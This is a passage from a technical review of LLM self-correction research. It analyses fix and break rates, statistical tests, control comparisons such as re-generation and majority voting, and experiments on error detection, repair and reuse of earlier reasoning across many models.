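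The gain in accuracy can mislead as a comparison of how well models review, because it also depends on their starting accuracy. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested a review that consisted of asking the question again, using the GSM8K mathematics problems. Llama-3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama's fix rate was 44.9% and its break rate 8.3%; GPT-4 Turbo's fix rate was 23.9% and its break rate 3.2%. With Llama's rates at GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy, the equation gives a loss of 4.9 points, over three times GPT-4 Turbo's actual loss. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates at Llama's starting accuracy, it gives a gain of 4.7 points.

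Yang and colleagues proposed a rescaled score to remove the influence of first-pass accuracy, but some of that influence remains. A review with *f* = 20% and *b* = 5% scores 0.65 when the model starts at 50% accuracy and 0.50 when it starts at 80%. Reporting *a*, *f* and *b* separately is simpler and loses no information.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems graded by difficulty, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their work. They lost 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The paper explains this by the same arithmetic.

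### Why the rates are not constants

Applying a fix rate measured at one starting accuracy to another, as in the Llama comparison, assumes that the errors are equally fixable at both, which is probably false. If 50 of 100 errors are slips that a review fixes 40% of the time, and the other 50 are misunderstandings that it never fixes, the first round fixes 20% of the errors. That leaves 30 slips and 50 misunderstandings, so the next round fixes 12 of 80 errors, or 15%, even though the model hasn't changed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar difference between models in its "error depth hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to correct.

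In the five-round experiments, both of Llama-3 8B's rates stayed nearly constant, but Reitich found a larger problem when the mix of tasks changed. He had one model solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution, then used the measured rates to predict accuracy on new problems. Predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty. When the new problems were all of one difficulty level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

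He also measured rates on GSM8K, where one model chose between two answers written by another. This is one of the few results that bear on longer text:

| Length of problem | First-answer accuracy | Estimated fix rate | Estimated break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 sentences | 77.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% | +2.6 points |
| 6–13 sentences | 53.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% | −2.2 points |

The long problems left far more errors to fix, but choosing between answers lowered accuracy because the rates themselves had worsened. The evidence is weak, since there were only 134 long problems, the net loss was three answers, and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features of the text. Still, the result shows how the hypothesis about demanding free text could fail even though more errors leave more room for improvement.

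### What an average hides

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.0% before a review and 34.5% after it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that the model fixed its answers to 12.75% of all questions and broke its answers to 13.25%, or 51 and 53 out of every 400. It therefore fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. Although overall accuracy barely changed, these changes matter to anyone who relies on individual predictions, such as a doctor reading one patient's label.

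The log of paired answers also allows a sharper statistical test, McNemar's, which ignores the items that stayed right or stayed wrong and checks whether fixes outnumber breaks by more than chance would explain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a comparison of two methods on 20 items. Only the first method is right on 8 items, only the second is right on 1, and the two agree on the other 11, so their accuracy differs by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, like heads and tails in nine coin tosses, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time.

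The same accuracy gain can be strong or weak evidence that the review helps, depending on how many answers changed. If a review fixes 12 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 2, accuracy rises by one percentage point, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If it fixes 20 and breaks 10, accuracy rises by the same amount, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

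Pairing also reduces the margin of error. Questions that are easy in one pass tend to be easy in the other, so the average difference per question varies less than the difference between two averages treated as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain in precision "free". It also recommends grouping related questions when calculating the margin. Ten questions about one clinical note are not independent tests, since a model that misreads the note may get several of them wrong.

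### Correct labels as a stopping rule

The early dispute over self-correction depended on a detail of measurement. Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (this time without the relevant Wikipedia passages). Models from 2023 wrote an answer, then feedback on it, then a new answer, for at most two rounds.

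In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct label and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had no labels and had to decide whether to keep its answer. All scores are percentages.

| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5**, first pass | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| Review with labels | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| One review, no labels | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
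| Two reviews, no labels | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| **GPT-4**, first pass | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Review with labels | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| One review, no labels | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| Two reviews, no labels | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

As with Reflexion, stopping once the answer matches the label sets the break rate to zero, so the fixed point is 100% even for a poor reviewer, as long as its fix rate is above zero. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knew an answer was wrong and made two different guesses among the other four would fix half of the errors. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with labels, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached with labels.

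Without the labels, no model improved on its first answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA partly because its prompt told it to "find problems with your answer". Huang and colleagues add that the wrong options in this set often look relevant, so a model told to find problems can easily switch to one of them. They also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo. After two rounds with the best of these, it got one fewer answer right out of 200 on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did far worse with one of the same prompts, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K over two rounds.

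These samples were small for every model except GPT-3.5, and the published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. On GSM8K, GPT-4 dropped from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, Reitich calculates that the review fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. If it fixed none and broke 8, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but if it fixed 9 and broke 17, the figure is about 17%. A complete log would have settled whether the drop was convincing. In the version with labels, the review could not break right answers by design, so the rise to 195 means it fixed exactly four.

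The models are long obsolete, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. The objection to the stopping rule applies to any model, though, because a program that already has the correct label doesn't need a prediction.

### Comparisons that isolate the review

Even a real gain may come from something other than the review. Re-generation, in which the model answers again without seeing its first answer, shows how many answers would have changed anyway. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the items right, always gets 20% wrong, and is right half of the time on the other 20%. Its first-pass accuracy is 70%. When it answers everything again, it fixes 5 of every 30 wrong answers and breaks 5 of every 70 right ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the fix rate is 17% and the break rate is 7%, without any review. A review with a fix rate of 20% would be only three percentage points above that.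 Tao and colleagues' comparison of models with people includes a re-generation control.

The instruction to answer again must not contain any information about the first answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models with a retry message stating that the previous answer was incorrect. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some were not corrections in any useful sense, because marking an answer to a yes-or-no question as wrong reveals the right one.

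A review also has to outperform other uses of the same computation. The usual alternative is self-consistency, a majority vote over independent answers. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. Debate with six responses raised this to 83.2%, but a vote over six answers raised it to 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

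Calls are only a rough measure of cost, because a critique may be much shorter than a full solution. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that each method generated and compared it with a vote that used the same number. He tested small Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Self-Refine ran for three rounds. Reflexion normally retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, so he added a forced version that always retried. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters:

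| Method | Test | Accuracy | Vote at equal tokens | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | GSM8K | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| Forced Reflexion | GSM8K | 87.3% | 92.9% | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
| Self-Refine | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Forced Reflexion | MATH-500 | 63.3% | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

Self-Refine scored the same as a single chain of thought on both tests but used almost five times as many tokens. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, which also covered planning and debate, and in ten the method did reliably worse. With unmodified Reflexion, the smallest model judged all its answers correct and never retried, so its respectable score was that of a single attempt. Logging how often the review runs would reveal this.

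One of Mirzaei's tests takes compute out of the comparison. The model wrote eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common one. Choosing the most common answer was better by 5.3 to 17.3 points for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the difference shrank to 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too small to distinguish from zero. Because self-assessment caught up within this narrow range of sizes, the result is weak evidence about much larger models. With 150 questions, the study could typically detect only differences of at least about five or six points.

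If the review adds a single second pass, a vote with the same number of calls has only two answers. Breaking ties at random then gives the same average accuracy as one answer, so re-generation is the more informative control. A vote over three answers shows how much one more call would help. If every call has to process a long input, such as a ten-page clinical note, processing the input may take more compute than generating the output, and the number of calls is then a better measure of compute than the number of generated tokens.

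Newer studies still leave this comparison out. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 gained nearly 12 points on open-ended BBEH questions using three calls, but it does not include a vote over three answers. The improvement is real, but it could come from the critique or simply from the extra attempts.

The first prompt also deserves as much care as the review prompt. The usual example of this problem is Self-Refine's keyword task, where the first prompt did not clearly require all of the words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, the share of words included rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls. When they stated in the first prompt that all of the words must be included, one call reached 81.8%. Applying the original review to these texts lowered the share to 75.1%. With the note about the fall, the same mistake would be to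 say only in the review prompt that a prescription does not prove the patient was taking the drug.

### Measures of stability

**Agreement across runs** measures how consistently a model gives the same answer when run again, which none of the figures above measure. It is the share of pairs of runs that give the same label for the same input, averaged over all inputs. If ten runs on the note about the fall give "no" eight times and "yes" twice, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 64%. Each run has to repeat both passes, because repeating only the review on a stored first answer misses the variation from the first pass.

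**The rate of label changes under paraphrase** is the share of inputs whose label changes when the tester rewords the question or the text without changing its meaning. Some of those labels would have changed on a repeat run with the original wording. If 12% change after rewording and 9% change between identical runs, about 3 percentage points are due to the rewording.

**The performance drop under altered input** is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on versions with, for example, irrelevant details added. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, measured it by inserting irrelevant steps into the worked examples in a prompt. Their results for GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9 show why the drop needs the two accuracies beside it:

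| | Clean examples | Irrelevant steps added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 46.4% | 32.1% | 14.3 points |
| Intrinsic reflection | 24.3% | 15.0% | 9.3 points |
| Self-consistency | 61.5% | 42.1% | 19.4 points |

Reflection's accuracy drops the least because it is by far the lowest, which leaves few correct answers to lose. Self-consistency's accuracy drops the most but is still the highest in both conditions.

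Like a gain from reflection, a drop in accuracy on altered inputs is a difference between averages, so it can hide changes that offset each other. Testers can show these changes in the same table of four outcomes, with the original and altered inputs in place of the two passes. To avoid rewarding a model that is consistently wrong, they can also report the share of inputs that the model gets right in every run and every version.

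## Why a second look fixes some errors and misses others

To fix a wrong answer, a model has to detect the error and then produce the right answer, so the fix rate depends on both abilities. If a review changes 40% of a model's wrong answers and half of those changes produce the right answer, the fix rate is 20%. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the model misses its errors, or that it detects them and replaces them with new ones. The break rate depends only on error detection, at least where a question has a single right answer, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

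### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote 2,186 chains of thought for five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. At least three people checked each chain and marked the first faulty step, except in the bracket task, where a program marked most of the chains. The annotators almost always agreed.

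Tyen and colleagues asked five models from 2023 to name the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning or reply that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall when it judged each step in a separate call. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on the chains it had written itself. Reasoning at length about each step raised GPT-4's score on tracking objects from 65.3% to 90.7% but lowered its score on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%. The more output a prompt asked for, the more often the models reported mistakes in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call gives a model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

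Researchers tested whether PaLM 2 could repair a reasoning error when given its true location. A program deleted the faulty step and everything after it, and the model wrote a different step in its place and finished the chain of reasoning. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task (PaLM 2, 2023) | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
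|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving PaLM 2 the error's location raised the fix rate by between 7 and 24 points, which supports the claim that finding errors was a bottleneck. The paper's title overstates the model's ability to correct errors, since more than half of the wrong answers in every task stayed wrong even with the exact location. The repair also differed from an ordinary review because the program had deleted the faulty step, so PaLM 2 continued from sound reasoning without seeing its mistake.

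A model can become worse at correcting its errors when it is prompted with its own guess about where the error is. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave three older models their own wrong solutions to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. When the prompt included the model's guess at the faulty step, GPT-3.5's fix rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper concludes that such hints hurt all the models, but its table shows DeepSeek-Chat improving from 5 to 8 fixes out of 30.

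The same experiment shows that a model can fix answers it does not identify as wrong. When asked whether its solutions were correct, Claude 3 Haiku called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect, yet it fixed 43 when told to check each step and correct any errors. Presumably it solved some of the problems again while checking them. GPT-3.5 called 137 of its 168 wrong solutions incorrect and fixed 45. Its 82% detection score is weak evidence that it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

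An instruction can also lead a model to the right answer without the model finding any error. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) used questions about people whose descriptions leave the answer open, so "unknown" is always correct and any other answer reveals a stereotype. Instructions to avoid bias raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age. These instructions favored caution, which was always right on such questions. But in a separate test of whether the model could identify the stereotyped group, the review lowered its score for four of six kinds of bias.

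### People and models on the same questions

Tao and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of these abilities by putting people and models through the same two passes. In the first, each gave an answer and a short explanation. In the second, each saw the task again with an earlier answer and had to agree or disagree with it. The earlier answer could be their own, that of another person or model of the same kind, or one from the other group, with people judging models' answers and models judging people's. The prompt always described it as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own.

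There were three tasks:

- **IMDb-Rating** has 908 film reviews, and the task is to infer the rating from 1 to 10 that goes with each. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.
- **MalAlgoQA** has 709 mathematics questions. Each comes with a selected answer, which may be wrong, and the task is to pick which of four lines of reasoning leads to it.
- **TISER** has 250 questions about the order and timing of events in a passage. Answers are free-form, and a separate language model marks them.

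The five main models date from mid-2024 to January 2025. The human participants were non-experts in India with at least a high-school education. Each task had about 10 to 15 participants, with a target of five answers per item.

| First pass → second pass | IMDb-Rating (error) | MalAlgoQA (accuracy) | TISER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
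| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| People, majority vote | 1.75 → 1.51 | 90.3% → 97.6% | 44.8% → 58.0% |

In the relative terms that Tao and colleagues report, the models' results on film ratings worsened by 5.1% to 29.2%, while the average person's improved by 17.8%. Claude's 29.2% decline corresponds to a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 1.43 rating points instead of 1.26, a difference of only 0.17. On the other two tasks, the models' relative gains ranged from −3.0% to +2.2%, while people averaged +6.0% and +4.7%.

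People started well behind the models on film ratings and TISER, so they had more errors to fix. MalAlgoQA allows a fairer comparison, because the average person and Claude 3.5 both started at about 83%. On the second pass, the person gained 5 points and Claude lost 1.4. The majority votes are harder to interpret. The agreement statistics for the second pass combine people's reviews of their own answers with their reviews of other people's, which gives about twice as many judgments per item as the first pass. If the majority votes used the same pool, some of the 13-point rise on TISER came from having more voters.

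Two newer models did no better on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, which is within the normal variation between runs, and GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues ran every test ten times with a review and ten times with re-generation. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse with the review than with re-generation. On MalAlgoQA and TISER, four of the five showed no significant difference. The exception was Claude 3.5, which did worse with the review on MalAlgoQA (80.9% against 82.9%) but better on TISER (54.8% against 53.0%).

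That last result contradicts the paper's statement that no review produced a significant improvement over re-generation. Its p-value is 0.0018, which remains significant after a correction for all 15 comparisons. The gain of 1.8 points matches the average person's gain on that task, but it amounts to only four or five questions out of 250. The test rules out luck in the model's sampling, but because all ten runs used the same questions, it does not establish that the gain would carry over to other questions, and the same is true of the losses.

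**Noticing errors.** On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can detect their errors on such questions. Some of the difference would arise even without detection, because models' answers vary most on the questions they find hard, as in the earlier example of re-generation. On film ratings the ratio was 0.9 to 1.6, so the models changed right and wrong ratings about equally often.

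A review can lower accuracy even if it changes wrong answers much more often than right ones. If it changes 25% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and a third of the changed wrong answers become right, it corrects about 8% of the wrong answers. At 80% accuracy, it would have to correct more than 20% of them to raise the score.

To measure how well models fix errors, separately from how well they find them, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. With four options, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the rest would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 fixed 37.2%. GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than guessing, and Mistral Large (17.1%) and Llama 3.1 (16.8%) did worse. All five models were still 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than in an ordinary review, partly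 because they kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right.

This complicates the earlier conclusion that models can repair an error once it is pointed out. PaLM 2's prompt gave the exact location of the error and left out the faulty step, while the prompts for these models said only whether the answer was correct and still included the old answer and its explanation. Either difference could explain the poor repairs.

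In Tao and colleagues' tests on MalAlgoQA, reviewing seems to have pulled the models' answers toward a default instead of correcting particular mistakes. The researchers converted the models' explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that similar explanations lie close together. For each question, they estimated each model's usual response by averaging the explanations it gave when it answered afresh. After a review, all five models' explanations were closer to that average than their first explanations had been, while people's explanations moved slightly away from it.

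Reviews of answers written by others fit this account. On film ratings, models mostly made each other's answers worse but improved people's. People's first ratings were less accurate, so a pull toward the model's own default would have helped. People's reviews rarely did net harm, whoever wrote the answers. Tao and colleagues caution that other mechanisms, including anchoring on the earlier text, could also explain the losses on film ratings.

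Some of the losses in the table came from the instruction to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the loss shrank but did not disappear. In a further experiment on MalAlgoQA with up to five passes, the models gained almost nothing after the first review, whether they reviewed their own answers or another model's.

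### Can a review help without new information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that, without outside information, a review cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. If that were true of real models, intrinsic reflection could never work, on free text or anything else.

The argument does hold for an ideal reasoner. Let *x* be the text and the question, *y*\* the right answer and *ŷ* the first answer. The reasoner produced *ŷ* from *x*, perhaps with some random choice, and without access to *y*\*. Once *x* is known, *ŷ* therefore carries no further information about *y*\*:

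*P*(*y*\* | *x*, *ŷ*) = *P*(*y*\* | *x*)

An ideal reasoner has already worked out everything that *x* implies, so rereading its answer changes neither its probabilities nor its best choice. The general principle, called the data-processing inequality, is that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else.

A real model has not worked out everything that *x* implies. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. The number determines which two, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty to reduce. Someone with limited time might guess 83 and 103, multiply them, get 8,549 and know that the guess was wrong. The check gave them a new fact without any outside information. Similarly, the clause about apixaban running out was already in the note about the woman who fell, and a model that missed it on the first pass can find it on the second.

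*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this by measuring how much information a particular observer, with limited modelling and computing power, can use for prediction. Unlike the standard measure of information, this one can increase through computation. An encrypted message and its plain version contain the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but only the plain one is useful to an ordinary reader. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) also treats the increase as relative to whoever uses the result, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

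In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model cannot create information it lacks, but argue that it may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Finding a model's most probable reply can take an enormous search, while computing the probability of a given reply is easy. They had models write 50 replies to each question and kept the one to which the same model assigned the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable token at every step. The result shows that a model's assessment of its own output can contain useful information, although the method involves no written review.

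Tao and colleagues' measurements do not test the ideal case either. They estimate *p*, the share of ten runs in which a model gives the right answer, and compute −log₂ *p* before and after the review. They count a fall in this quantity as information gained, so a model whose *p* rises from 25% to 50% gains one bit. As they acknowledge, this is the change in *p* on a logarithmic scale. The equation for an ideal reasoner does not limit *p* for a model that started out short of ideal. People in their study gained from reviewing their own answers without outside information, and an argument that ruled out any gain for models would also rule out theirs.

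*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that these models extracted so little because the same system produces the answer and checks it. People, by contrast, may have partly independent systems for monitoring their own thinking, though the paper offers this as a hypothesis for future studies.

### When a second reading does extract more

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* gives unusually direct evidence that a model can gain from text it already has. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven models the same prompt twice in a row within one call. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so if a question follows a long passage, the model can't use the question when it first processes the passage. It can when it processes the repeated copy, because the question has already appeared.

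Without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. When the models reasoned step by step, the effect nearly vanished, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues note that such reasoning often starts by restating the prompt anyway.

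What is repeated also matters. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, up to five times, in reading-comprehension tests of five models and found no significant improvement. In a review, a second pass that shows the model the whole note again could still raise accuracy without any checking. A tester can find out whether it does by repeating the note in the first prompt as well.

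Checking works best where the task makes it easy. In SAT problems, the solver has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding an assignment may take a long search, but checking one only takes substituting the values. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, all five models improved on SAT after a review without outside feedback:

| Model | SAT, before → after | Fix rate | Break rate |
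|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |

The rates, calculated from the published counts, are far better than any on MalAlgoQA. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the four models other than Gemini Pro corrected 10% to 19% of their wrong answers and changed 52% to 77% of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because only 9.5% to 16.5% of their initial answers were right. A model that changes most of its right answers is probably generating new answers more than correcting old ones, but the study has no re-generation control to distinguish the two.

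The contrast agrees with the 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no earlier work in which prompted self-feedback succeeded on general tasks but identified some tasks with properties exceptionally suited to it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* also examined which properties matter. Two language models scored the sub-tasks of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, on how much reasoning they need and how easily someone could verify an answer. The average gain from a review had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the amount of reasoning and 0.65 with ease of verification, where 1 is perfect agreement. On sub-tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, reviews had no effect or made results worse.

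The correlation with reasoning gives some support to the hypothesis about demanding free text, though harder sub-tasks may simply have left more errors to fix. The stronger correlation with verification suggests that a second look helps when the text contains something the model can check its answer against. In the note about the fall, one clause shows whether the patient still had tablets. A film review may be long and require much inference, but it has no sentence that settles whether the rating was a seven or an eight.

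### Reusing the old reasoning

A review can extract something new only if the model goes back to the input. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models that accept both images and text do this. They used 800 pairs of similar images, with one question per pair whose answer differs between the two images. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then replaced that image with the other, left the old reasoning in place and prompted the model to re-examine the problem.

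The test included only image pairs for which the model had answered correctly on each image alone, so it could solve both. Yet in the review, five of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the right answer for the new image in only 35.3% of cases. In 39.2%, they repeated the answer to the old image.

To find which part of the old reasoning was responsible, Fan and colleagues deleted parts of it. Across all 16 models, deleting the observations and deductions that supported the old answer raised the share of right answers by 43.8 percentage points more than deleting an equal length of other text. Deleting the stated final answer had little effect on which answer the models favored. Hiding a model's first answer but leaving its explanation in the prompt would therefore probably not stop that answer from influencing the review.

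The swapped images are artificial, but the researchers also collected errors that four models made on ordinary questions. They compared how often each model got the question right with its faulty reasoning in the prompt and without it:

| Model | Errors fixed with the old reasoning | Errors fixed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
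| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Keeping the old reasoning lowered scores by 18 to 26 points, and by more for the "Thinking" versions, which are reasoning models. Keeping the reasoning behind a right answer may well make a model less likely to change that answer, but this comparison could not detect that benefit because every first answer in it was wrong.

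Fan and colleagues then added a request for a fresh answer and blocked the model's internal access to the old reasoning while it processed the request and replied. In the swapped-image test, this raised the share of right answers from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut repeats of the old answer from 39.2% to 3.7%. Many replies matched neither the right answer nor the old one, so removing the old reasoning's influence did not guarantee a correct reading of the image. A version that only changed the prompt gave no reliable improvement, which suggests that adding a sentence such as "look at the input again" is unlikely to solve the problem.

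The inputs in these experiments were images, so it is an inference that the same thing happens with clinical notes or chat messages. The old reasoning was text, and models may find it easier to return to a written note than to a picture. An ordinary review also differs in that the input stays the same. Still, a model can take the same shortcut in either case, because its explanation of a first answer is a short, organised account of the evidence that already points to a conclusion. If its first explanation of the note about the fall lists the prescription but leaves out the empty supply, a review based on that explanation will miss the supply again.

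### Recovering from inserted errors

Models sometimes catch a mistake while reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven openly available models begin solving mathematics problems. After 100 tokens, another model altered the solution, for example by moving a decimal point or turning a multiplication into a division. The first model then continued as though it had written the error itself, without being told to check anything.

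| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
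| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, without reasoning training, still reached the right answer in more than 40% of cases, while the three smallest models mostly carried the error through to the end. QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered in 66.4% of GSM8K cases when it had written the opening itself, but in only 24.0% when a different model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that its checking depends on the style of the text it is continuing.

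Recovery in the same reply may be easier than a separate review because the model has not yet given a final answer. Models also correct an error less often when it appears to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted identical errors into models' own output and into text from a user. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, it reports an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. This rate measures how often a model fails to correct an error in its own output that it can correct in a user's text. Appending the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%, so most of these models could correct the errors but did not do so unprompted. As in the earlier tests of "Wait", the errors were planted, so there is no break rate.

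Planted errors are also easier to catch than many natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 wrote that the problem stated 1.2 and corrected the calculation. The error contradicted a number in the input, so the model could find it by comparing the two. A wrong answer about the fall can rest entirely on true statements about the prescription, so a model could check each one against the note and find no contradiction. To correct the answer, it would have to look for a clause that its reasoning never mentioned.

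## What the review does on free text

If a review works by finding words that contradict the first answer, its effect should depend on both the content of the text and how much reasoning the task requires. The tasks in experiments on free text range from making a single judgement about a research abstract to extracting a dozen linked facts from a pathology report.

### One judgement about a short text

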